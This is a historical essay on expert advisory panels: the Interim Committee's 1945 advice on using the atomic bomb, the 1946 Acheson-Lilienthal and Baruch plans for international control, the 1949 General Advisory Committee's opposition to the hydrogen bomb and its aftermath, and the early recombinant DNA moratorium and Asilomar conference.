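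The meeting began at ten on 31 May, with the Scientific Panel, Marshall and Groves in attendance. The members spent most of the morning on postwar questions, including what to tell the Soviet Union. A harmless demonstration of the bomb came up only over lunch, when Lawrence suggested that it might persuade Japan to surrender. Others replied that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. Lawrence recalled in August that Oppenheimer and Groves had said the only way to demonstrate the bomb was "to attack a real target of built-up structures".

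Some of these objections are stronger than others. Nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb, and Stimson later wrote that even the planned test in New Mexico could not prove that one dropped from an aircraft would work. But the objections about prisoners and anti-aircraft fire apply only to a demonstration over Japan that the United States announced in advance. They don't apply to the demonstration that scientists in Chicago proposed eleven days later, which would be held on an empty island before foreign observers.

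Marshall had left by the time the committee discussed targets that afternoon. Stimson summarized what he took to be the general view, that the United States could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make "a profound psychological impression" on as many of the inhabitants as possible. These aims were hard to reconcile with a single bomb, but Conant suggested wording that seemed to do so, "a vital war plant" with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Burr cites the historian Barton Bernstein's view that this was an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the workers' families lived in the houses. The committee formally adopted the recommendation on 1 June, after meeting the industrialists who had built the bomb factories, and added that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision".

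The notes of the meeting are too thin to settle why Stimson agreed. Malloy suggests several reasons: the weapon was already built for cities, air raids had already burned many of them, and Stimson may have seen Conant's mixed target, with Kyoto off the list, as a tolerable compromise. The wording probably also helped, because it let him believe that the bomb had a military target. Groves apparently knew otherwise. The Target Committee had decided three days earlier to ignore factories, and Groves did not correct Stimson or Conant, then or later.

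The crews on Tinian chose their own aiming points, to do the most damage to each city as a whole. At Hiroshima they aimed at a bridge in the centre. The Nagasaki bomb missed its aiming point and exploded over an industrial valley, where hills shielded part of the city. This accidental target fitted the committee's description more closely than the centre of Hiroshima did.

The meeting may still have mattered. On 30 May Stimson had the authority and, it seems, the will to reject the Target Committee's approach, and by the next afternoon he had accepted a version of it. If he would otherwise have insisted on a naval base, the committee saved the existing plan, which would count as steering. But Groves and Oppenheimer, who argued hardest against a demonstration, were not members of the committee and could have made the same case to Stimson in his office. More likely the meeting made it easier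 for him to accept a plan that he would have found difficult to stop.

### Terms of surrender

Secrecy kept the committee from considering whether to promise the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, a question closely tied to the use of the bomb. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman to make that promise. Grew thought surrender very unlikely without it. Stimson was sympathetic, but at a meeting the next day he said the timing was wrong. He wrote in his diary that some of those present were not allowed to know about the bomb, which he called "the real feature which would govern the whole situation".

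Two days later, the people who were allowed to know about the bomb met without an expert on Japan. Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The Allies' final demand for surrender, the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, contained no promise about the emperor.

Historians disagree about whether such a promise would have ended the war. Gar Alperovitz treats it as a real alternative to the bomb, while Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably have fought on. The Interim Committee never compared the two courses, so it could not have told Truman which was better.

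### Three objections

On 2 June Arthur Compton told scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory what the committee had concluded. Some of them, including Leo Szilard, formed their own committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, and finished a report within about ten days. They argued that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, unless governments agreed to control it. They also argued that other countries would hardly trust the United States to negotiate such an agreement if it had secretly built an indiscriminate weapon and used it without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island", and then giving Japan an ultimatum. They said the United States should consider using the bomb only if Japan refused and both the United Nations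 and the American public approved.

The Scientific Panel replied on 16 June in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which runs to fewer than 400 words. The four physicists noted that their colleagues disagreed, but they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They then disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised. That admission is awkward because whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was a political and military question. The physicists could say what a demonstration would look like, but they had no special knowledge of how the Japanese cabinet would react.

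On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel and repeated its own earlier advice. The panel had also wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. The committee moved a little towards this position by recommending that Truman inform Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference, but Truman did little more than hint at the bomb to him.

The Chicago scientists were not united behind Franck. When Arthur Compton had more than 150 of them polled, about two thirds chose some kind of preliminary demonstration, but some of these wanted it on a military target and others somewhere uninhabited. Szilard then circulated a petition, which about 68 scientists signed. They wanted the United States to publish detailed surrender terms, but they did not rule out military use. The petition is dated 17 July, when Truman was at Potsdam, and he never saw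 it.

One member, Bard, changed his mind. In a memorandum of 27 June, he wrote that Japan should have a "preliminary warning", so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Harrison passed this to Stimson the next day. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also raised it with Truman, who replied that he had already looked into it thoroughly. Bernstein notes that Bard later denied any such meeting, and the White House appointment logs support his denial. The recommendation did not change.

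### Kyoto

Stimson had more success acting alone, when he kept Kyoto off the target list. He had visited the city in the 1920s and objected to bombing it because it was Japan's ancient capital and cultural centre. The Target Committee had ranked it first partly for a related reason, that its educated residents would be better able to understand what the bomb meant. Years later Groves still considered Stimson's objection interference, though he also said Kyoto should put up a statue to Stimson.

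Stimson went over his reasons for sparing Kyoto with Truman again at Potsdam on 24 July. He argued that destroying the city would be a "wanton act" and might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed emphatically, and Kyoto stayed off the target list.

Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list passes all four tests. Kyoto was the first choice, Stimson departed from the plan, the Air Force obeyed him, and nobody reversed the decision before the war ended. His demand was specific and anyone could check it, he had the authority to enforce it, and he kept returning to it for nearly two months. The committee's "war plant" recommendation had none of these advantages. But Stimson only changed which city the bomb would destroy, since Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the list.

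On 25 July General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, ordered the Air Force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Further bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready", so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision. Britain, which had a say under a wartime agreement, had already consented, as minutes published by the State Department confirm.

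### How much did Truman decide?

For decades most people knew this history through Stimson's article in *Harper's* in February 1947. In his account, American leaders faced an invasion of Japan that would begin on 1 November 1945, might last until late 1946 and could cause over a million American casualties. He wrote that the Interim Committee "carefully considered" a warning and a demonstration and found both impractical. He called the bomb "our least abhorrent choice" because its shock could persuade the emperor and his advisers to surrender.

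Stimson also wrote that the committee was "entirely advisory" and that he had reached the same conclusions independently, which would mean that it did not change his mind. His letters and conversations in May make that independence hard to accept, because as late as 30 May he was resisting the kind of attack that the committee endorsed the next day. His statement that the committee "carefully considered" a demonstration is also generous. Members discussed the idea over one lunch and in the session that followed, then returned to it on 21 June after receiving the scientific panel's brief reply.

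Malloy's main disagreement with the traditional account is that he finds no evidence that any high-level official ever considered whether to use the bomb. Officials argued, sometimes heatedly, about how, where and when to use it. His best evidence comes from Stimson, who wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard any responsible member of the government suggest that the United States should not use atomic energy in war. It was also not certain in the spring of 1945 that the war would require either an invasion or an atomic bomb, since a blockade and conventional bombing were already crippling Japan and some officials wanted to soften the surrender terms.

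Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, goes further and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb as it is usually described. Truman inherited a project that was already running without him and did not interfere. His one real choice was to back Stimson on sparing Kyoto, and Wellerstein thinks he misunderstood it. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Other historians have read this as self-deception, but Wellerstein takes it literally in *What You May Not Know About Truman*. He thinks Truman probably believed he was choosing a military base over a city, and probably learned the truth about Hiroshima only on 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way.

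Truman's reaction on 10 August is good evidence that he had not understood that the plan was to destroy several cities. That day Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that nobody was to use it on Japan without "express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He might have reacted the same way if he had knowingly approved the plan, but his reaction is easier to explain if he had not.

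Other evidence suggests that Truman knew the bomb would be used on a city. In April Stimson had given him a memorandum stating that one bomb could destroy a whole city. On 6 June, when Stimson brought him the Interim Committee's advice, he complained that bombing cities might give the United States "the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He then worried that the Air Force would leave Japan so thoroughly bombed out that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson's remark about a "fair background" is hard to make sense of if the target was an isolated military base. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* and The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* both find Wellerstein's case persuasive. It is very persuasive on how little Truman had to do with the planning, but less so on what he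 believed about Hiroshima.

Officials may have issued even the order of 25 July without Truman's involvement. Malloy thinks they almost certainly discussed it with him, but Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman saw it.

All three accounts give the Interim Committee a small role. Whether to use the bomb was not an open question when the committee met. Stimson and Marshall made how to use it an open question for a few days, but the committee recommended something close to the existing plan. Where its wording differed from that plan, the crews followed the plan. The committee ratified the plan, which seems to have reassured Stimson before the bombing and the public after it.

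### The committee's own bill

The committee did work on its formal task. The longest item in the notes of its last meeting, on 19 July, is a draft law for controlling atomic energy in the United States, written by two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury (Interim Committee, 1945). They proposed a nine-member commission with sweeping powers, including over research. The committee wanted to pay the commissioners by the day rather than by salary, to make their positions less open to political pressure.

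Royall and Marbury had reserved four of the commission's nine seats for officers, two from the Army and two from the Navy. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the subject was mainly military, and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission reflected this. Conant also worried about the commission's power over university research, and Bush thought the censorship rules were too broad. The committee sent the draft back to two Army lieutenants for revision.

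In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the resulting bill. It no longer reserved seats on the commission for military officers, but it allowed them to serve, and it kept heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many of the project's scientists went to Washington to fight it, with much the same objections Bush and Conant had raised in July. The bill failed despite support from Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence. Truman had backed it at first, but his advisers warned that it would leave the president with too little control over the commission.

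Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed an amended version as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Congress kept strict secrecy and gave the military a formal liaison committee, but it put five full-time civilians in charge. Bush and Conant got the civilian commission they had asked for, after Congress had rejected their own committee's bill.

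## Two panels that advised nuclear restraint, in 1946 and 1949

In March 1946, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy in the United States, five State Department consultants proposed that an international authority own every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb. In October 1949, eight scientific advisers recommended against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer had a large part in both reports. David Lilienthal chaired the 1946 consultants and received the 1949 advice as head of the new Atomic Energy Commission.

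Neither panel secured the restraint it advised. The Soviet Union refused an altered version of the 1946 plan, and President Truman rejected the 1949 advice. No American panel could have made Stalin accept international control, but Truman could have chosen not to develop the hydrogen bomb, at least for a while.

### An authority that owns the uranium

The United States had already promised to seek international control before the consultants met, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from that promise. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject, so Washington needed a plan to present to it. In January 1946 James Byrnes, now secretary of state, gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. He did so partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from congressional committees, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe,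 2021).

Acheson's committee passed the detailed work to a five-man board. Lilienthal, its chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne were industrial executives. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, so he gave the others a course in atomic energy and then drafted most of the report. The board worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks.

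*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can serve power stations and bombs. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, and a factory that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a weapon. If countries may own such plants, inspectors have to judge what the owners intend, and those intentions may change after an inspection.

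The board proposed forbidding countries to own them. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium, run the mines, refineries and dangerous factories, and do research, including on weapons. Any separation plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory.

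Countries could still run their own power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in an isotope that made it useless as an explosive. Denaturing was the weak part of the plan. The board admitted that a country with a complex plant and a lot of skill could reverse it. Doubts spread so quickly after publication that General Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine the question, as the Department of State (1946) announced on 9 April in a notice on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners gambled on a speculative technical fix that later experience did not bear out. Without denaturing, many ordinary power stations would have counted as dangerous, and the authority would have had to run or watch far more of the industry.

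### What Baruch changed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. He also gave Baruch the power to change the plan, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the board. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

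His version returned mining and refining to private industry and left the authority owning only the most dangerous activities. It provided for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. It abolished, on atomic matters, the veto that the Soviet Union and the other great powers held in the Security Council. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would be giving up very little.

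The veto got most of the attention, although it probably mattered least. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, whatever the voting rules said. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, thought the order of the steps was a bigger problem. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to disclose both, after which the United States, with its bombs, factories and bombers intact, could decide whether to continue. The board's own plan had also left the American bombs until last, so Baruch made an existing problem worse.

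On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, which at the time meant the United States would destroy its own. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Historians believe the Soviet government never expected Washington to accept this. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American government was also negotiating for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

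### Too many reasons to fail

A more tactful American delegate would probably have got the same answer. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. He did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet territory, and a list of Soviet atomic plants would have shown American bombers what to target. Soviet officials expected that the United States would in practice control any international authority. The documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the talks carefully without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own.

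Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Any sequence of steps would have favoured one side. American support was shallow because many officials wanted the bomb to defend Western Europe with a smaller army, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. They think better informed policymaking would not have been enough to change the outcome. The changes they list that might have been enough include Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 and a Soviet Union willing to accept second place.

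That seems right about the outcome, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The board did influence American policy. The five consultants had proposed giving the world's uranium to an international body, and three months later a recognisable version of their plan was official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that anyone could have drawn up so detailed a plan without a scientist such as Oppenheimer. Few committees have moved a government so far so quickly, but the plan also needed Soviet consent.

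### What nobody knew about the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most atomic scientists had expected it to take about that long, but the news shocked Washington. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for "a quantum jump", an effort on the hydrogen bomb comparable to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised it under the Atomic Energy Act. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included James Conant, Enrico Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. The chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe, so the other eight met in Washington on the last weekend of October.

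Physicists had been discussing this weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942. In the 1949 design, a fission bomb would heat a mass of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei began to fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the explosion was the size of whatever carried the bomb. But the deuterium would be hard to ignite and keep burning, because fusion needed a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees and the fuel would quickly lose its heat. Tritium, a much rarer form of hydrogen, would make ignition easier, but it had to be made in reactors, using neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary bombs.

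Nobody knew how much tritium a Super would need or whether the deuterium would keep burning, and only exploding a complete bomb could answer these questions. Oppenheimer thought the bomb might be so cumbersome that it would have to travel by "ox cart". By Teller's count, senior physicists had spent a total of only eleven months working on the Super between 1947 and 1949. Even so, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years.

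The military value was uncertain as well. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee and the president of Caltech, worked through the figures that December. By the cube-root rule for blast, a bomb with 1,000 times the energy does the same damage ten times as far away and destroys about 100 times the area. DuBridge thought 30 atomic bombs would do just as well as one Super against any realistic target. A Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. It would therefore do the work of 30 atomic bombs with the resources of eight, a ratio of nearly four to one. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge put the saving at a factor of two or three, which was worthwhile but far less than a factor of 1,000.

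### Six signatures and two

All eight members advised against an all-out programme, but they didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more fissionable material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. They also supported the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently.

The panel's members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant wrote the majority's annex, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith signed it with him. They warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and said that it "should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs as with a Super. They also argued that by not building it, the United States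 could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

Fermi and Rabi used harsher language but proposed a more flexible policy. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. American restraint would depend on the Soviet reply. The pledge could work without inspectors, because a country could not perfect a Super without testing it, and the United States would very probably detect the test from a distance. The proposal avoided the dispute over foreign inspectors that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, but the government never tried it.

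The reasoning in both annexes was incomplete. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out that the two groups never argued with each other on paper. Fermi and Rabi agreed that atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, so it is hard to see why a Soviet refusal should have obliged the United States to build one. The members also did not explain why they now wanted no work on the Super after supporting slow work on it since 1947.

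This was partly because several of them had only just changed their minds. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday of the meeting, according to Lilienthal's diary, Fermi thought the country had to explore it, and Rabi disagreed outright with Conant. By Sunday evening Oppenheimer, Fermi and Rabi had all signed statements against it. Lilienthal, Rabi and DuBridge all credited the change to Conant, who had told Oppenheimer that the bomb would be built "over my dead body".

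### Seven minutes with the president

The five commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, told Truman in November that he, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build the bomb. Smyth also argued that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a programme already going at full speed.

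Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had been lobbying since early October. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Teller, the weapon's most consistent advocate, lobbied politicians and physicists. McMahon considered the advisers' report "suicidal", and his letter to Truman contains probably the best reply to it. He wrote that one hydrogen bomb might scorch 1,000 square miles, but so might 143 fission bombs, and he saw no moral difference between them. DuBridge answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should try to improve it rather than make it worse.

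On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Two days later Strauss wrote to Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds.

Truman asked three officials for a recommendation. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, favored it, so Acheson, by then secretary of state, had the deciding vote. Acheson heard Oppenheimer out, but an associate remembered him asking afterwards how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer seems to have concluded that he had lost, and he dropped his plan to appeal directly to Truman. He could not appeal to the public, because Truman had forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject.

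In January the Joint Chiefs sent a longer paper, in which they estimated that developing a single weapon to see whether it would work would cost $100 million to $200 million. Truman said the paper "made a lot of sense". Smyth and Pike began to waver. On 31 January 1950 the three officials met for the second time and recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting with them and told the country that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb".

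In a poll taken around that day, 73 percent supported the decision, although about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had been spying for the Soviet Union. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations to produce the bomb, before anyone knew whether it would work.

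Galison and Bernstein think Truman's decision was virtually inevitable, given his inclinations, his respect for Acheson and the mood of Congress. They doubt that the scientists' arguments on either side made much difference. The MAUD Committee and von Neumann's missile committee succeeded by telling officials that a weapon they wanted was feasible. The General Advisory Committee also said the weapon was probably feasible, but advised against developing it. Its case depended on a moral judgement and a forecast of Soviet behaviour, and Acheson had no reason to think physicists were better at either than he was.

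### The design that worked

For the next year, the committee seemed to have been right. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that a fusion reaction in deuterium would die out. Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising, and in November 1950 Dean warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs, compared with the eight DuBridge had assumed.

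Then, on 9 March 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed a design in which X-rays carry the fission bomb's energy to the fusion fuel and compress the fuel to a very high density. In the old design, the fission bomb was meant to heat the fuel. The original papers are secret, but Galison and Bernstein reconstructed this account from later statements, including one by Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war. The new design immediately removed many of the technical objections. Oppenheimer, who later called it "technically sweet", supported it at a conference he hosted that June.

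In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush tried to revive something like the Fermi-Rabi pledge. They wanted to postpone the first full test and seek a ban on all such tests while there was still nothing to copy. They found no support. Truman wanted to delay the test until after the presidential election, but gave up because his advisers thought even a short postponement too wasteful. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the vote, and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

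Bethe and Teller later disagreed about the origin of the new design. Bethe called it an inspiration that nobody could have predicted, and thought the calculations of 1950 would have led almost any other scientist to give up. Teller described it as a natural result of earlier work. Bethe was defending Oppenheimer against the charge of delaying the bomb, so he praised Teller's genius, while Teller, who believed the charge, had to play his own genius down. If Bethe was right, a bigger effort in the 1940s would have gained little, but if Teller was right, Soviet physicists would probably have found the same idea before long, whatever the United States did.

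### What waiting would have cost

In 1975 Herbert York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at very little risk. York was a former weapons designer and the first director of Livermore, the laboratory that the government set up after Teller lobbied for a rival to Los Alamos.

His argument depends on the dates of the Soviet tests. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. York estimates its yield at a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), probably less than the 500 kilotons of King, a pure fission bomb that the United States had tested the previous November. The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb in November 1955, three years after the first American one.

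York then supposes that the United States had built only better fission bombs and boosters, while the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. In the worst plausible case, the Soviet tests happen on their real dates. The August 1953 test alarms Washington into starting a crash programme, which produces a superbomb by the spring of 1956 if it moves at the pace of the real one. York thinks the Americans might have had one as early as September 1955, with the help of the better computers of 1953 and the results of the booster test. The two countries would have finished within months of each other, and that gap would have mattered little because building up a stockpile takes years.

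York thinks it more likely that the Americans would still have had the superbomb first. Without an American test to spur them on or its fallout to analyse, Soviet scientists would not have had one until 1957 or 1958. He also sees a chance, much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev could agree to do without the weapon.

The worst case is the more convincing of these because it uses the actual Soviet dates. King would also have done much of what the Super was meant to do. The thermonuclear test of November 1952 was twenty times as powerful as King, but by the cube-root rule a bomb of that size would destroy only about seven times the area. York's preferred case rests on a guess about how much the Soviets learned from American fallout, and in 1975 he had no Soviet records to check it against. The hope of a permanent agreement looks weaker still, since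 York himself says high-priority work began in both countries at about the same time, in the winter of 1949 to 1950.

York also compares only bombs, not missiles. The light warhead that made Atlas practical came from the programme Truman had approved, so a three-year delay in the bomb could have delayed the missile too. The Soviet R-7 was big enough not to need a light warhead. Waiting might have left the United States clearly behind in missiles by the end of the 1950s, though lighter fission warheads would have filled some of the gap.

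York is probably right that waiting would not have been a disaster, but too confident that the United States would have lost almost nothing by it. In both of his main cases, the country still builds the bomb that the majority said "should never be produced", about three years later than it did. Truman rejected the advice, so the committee steered nothing. If he had accepted it, the committee would most likely have delayed the bomb rather than prevented it.

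### The hearing

The committee's advice did change its members' careers. In the spring of 1952 several chemists who had favoured the hydrogen bomb, including Harold Urey, wrote to Truman to oppose another term for Oppenheimer. Teller told the FBI that he hoped to see Oppenheimer out of all his advisory posts, though he did not think him disloyal. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer. Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. That November William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, citing his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as part of the evidence.

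The main questions at the commission's security hearing in 1954 included why Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb in 1949 and whether he had kept obstructing it after Truman's decision. The second charge had some basis. In March 1950 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that the committee's "neutral" attitude was making it harder to recruit physicists. Later that year a panel under Oppenheimer called the hydrogen bomb a long-range project at best. But that was a fair reading of the calculations at the time, and Bradbury testified in Oppenheimer's favour.

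Galison and Bernstein count eight witnesses hostile to Oppenheimer, all of whom had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Several other supporters of the bomb, including von Neumann, testified for him. Teller said that the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945. He added that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he "understood better, and therefore trust more".

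At the end of June the commission declared Oppenheimer a security risk. Smyth, who had voted against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was the only commissioner to find in his favour. Fixed terms had given the committee's members some protection while they served, but the commission controlled the security clearances they needed to advise on secret weapons.

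## Asilomar and the committee that regulated recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did. It was a smaller request than the General Advisory Committee's in 1949 about the hydrogen bomb. The biologists wanted to delay one part of a young field, and most of the people they had to persuade were their own colleagues.

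People usually remember the episode as "Asilomar", after the conference centre in California where about 150 invited guests met the following February to decide how the work could resume. The conference may have mattered least of the three bodies involved. The National Academy of Sciences had already set up the small group behind the letter, under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. After the conference, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) wrote detailed rules for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and spent decades revising them. Of the three, only Berg's group and the RAC were appointed expert bodies.

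### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

Bacteria keep most of their genes on one long piece of DNA and a few on small loops called plasmids. A researcher can use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, cut another organism's DNA the same way, and mix the two in a test tube. Some of the loops close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the new gene every time they divide. The altered cell is still almost entirely bacterial, since the added DNA is less than a thousandth of what the bacterium already has, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official. But a bacterium with the right human gene might produce insulin.

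The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Berg planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that such bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer virus from one person to the next. Berg was annoyed at first, but after consulting other colleagues he postponed that part of the experiment.

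The evidence for this danger was thin even at the time. SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and the available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. This history comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH in 1975 and had to defend its rules, so he is very well informed but hardly neutral.

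### Eleven signatures

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a meeting in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy's president gave the job to Berg, who picked six colleagues and met them for a single day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

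In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

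Nobody enforced the pause, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds that scientists observed it universally, including those who thought it a mistake. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the most powerful version of the technique, had signed the letter.

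Molecular biologists had not always kept voluntary commitments to take precautions. A few years before the moratorium, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was worried about some hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted. The NIH agreed that he should share them only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions. According to Fredrickson, a number of them broke it. The moratorium may have held better because it was public and short, and because anyone who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results without admitting the violation.

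### Three and a half days in February

Berg made the final decision on whom to invite to Asilomar. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers decided in advance to exclude the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons from discussion.

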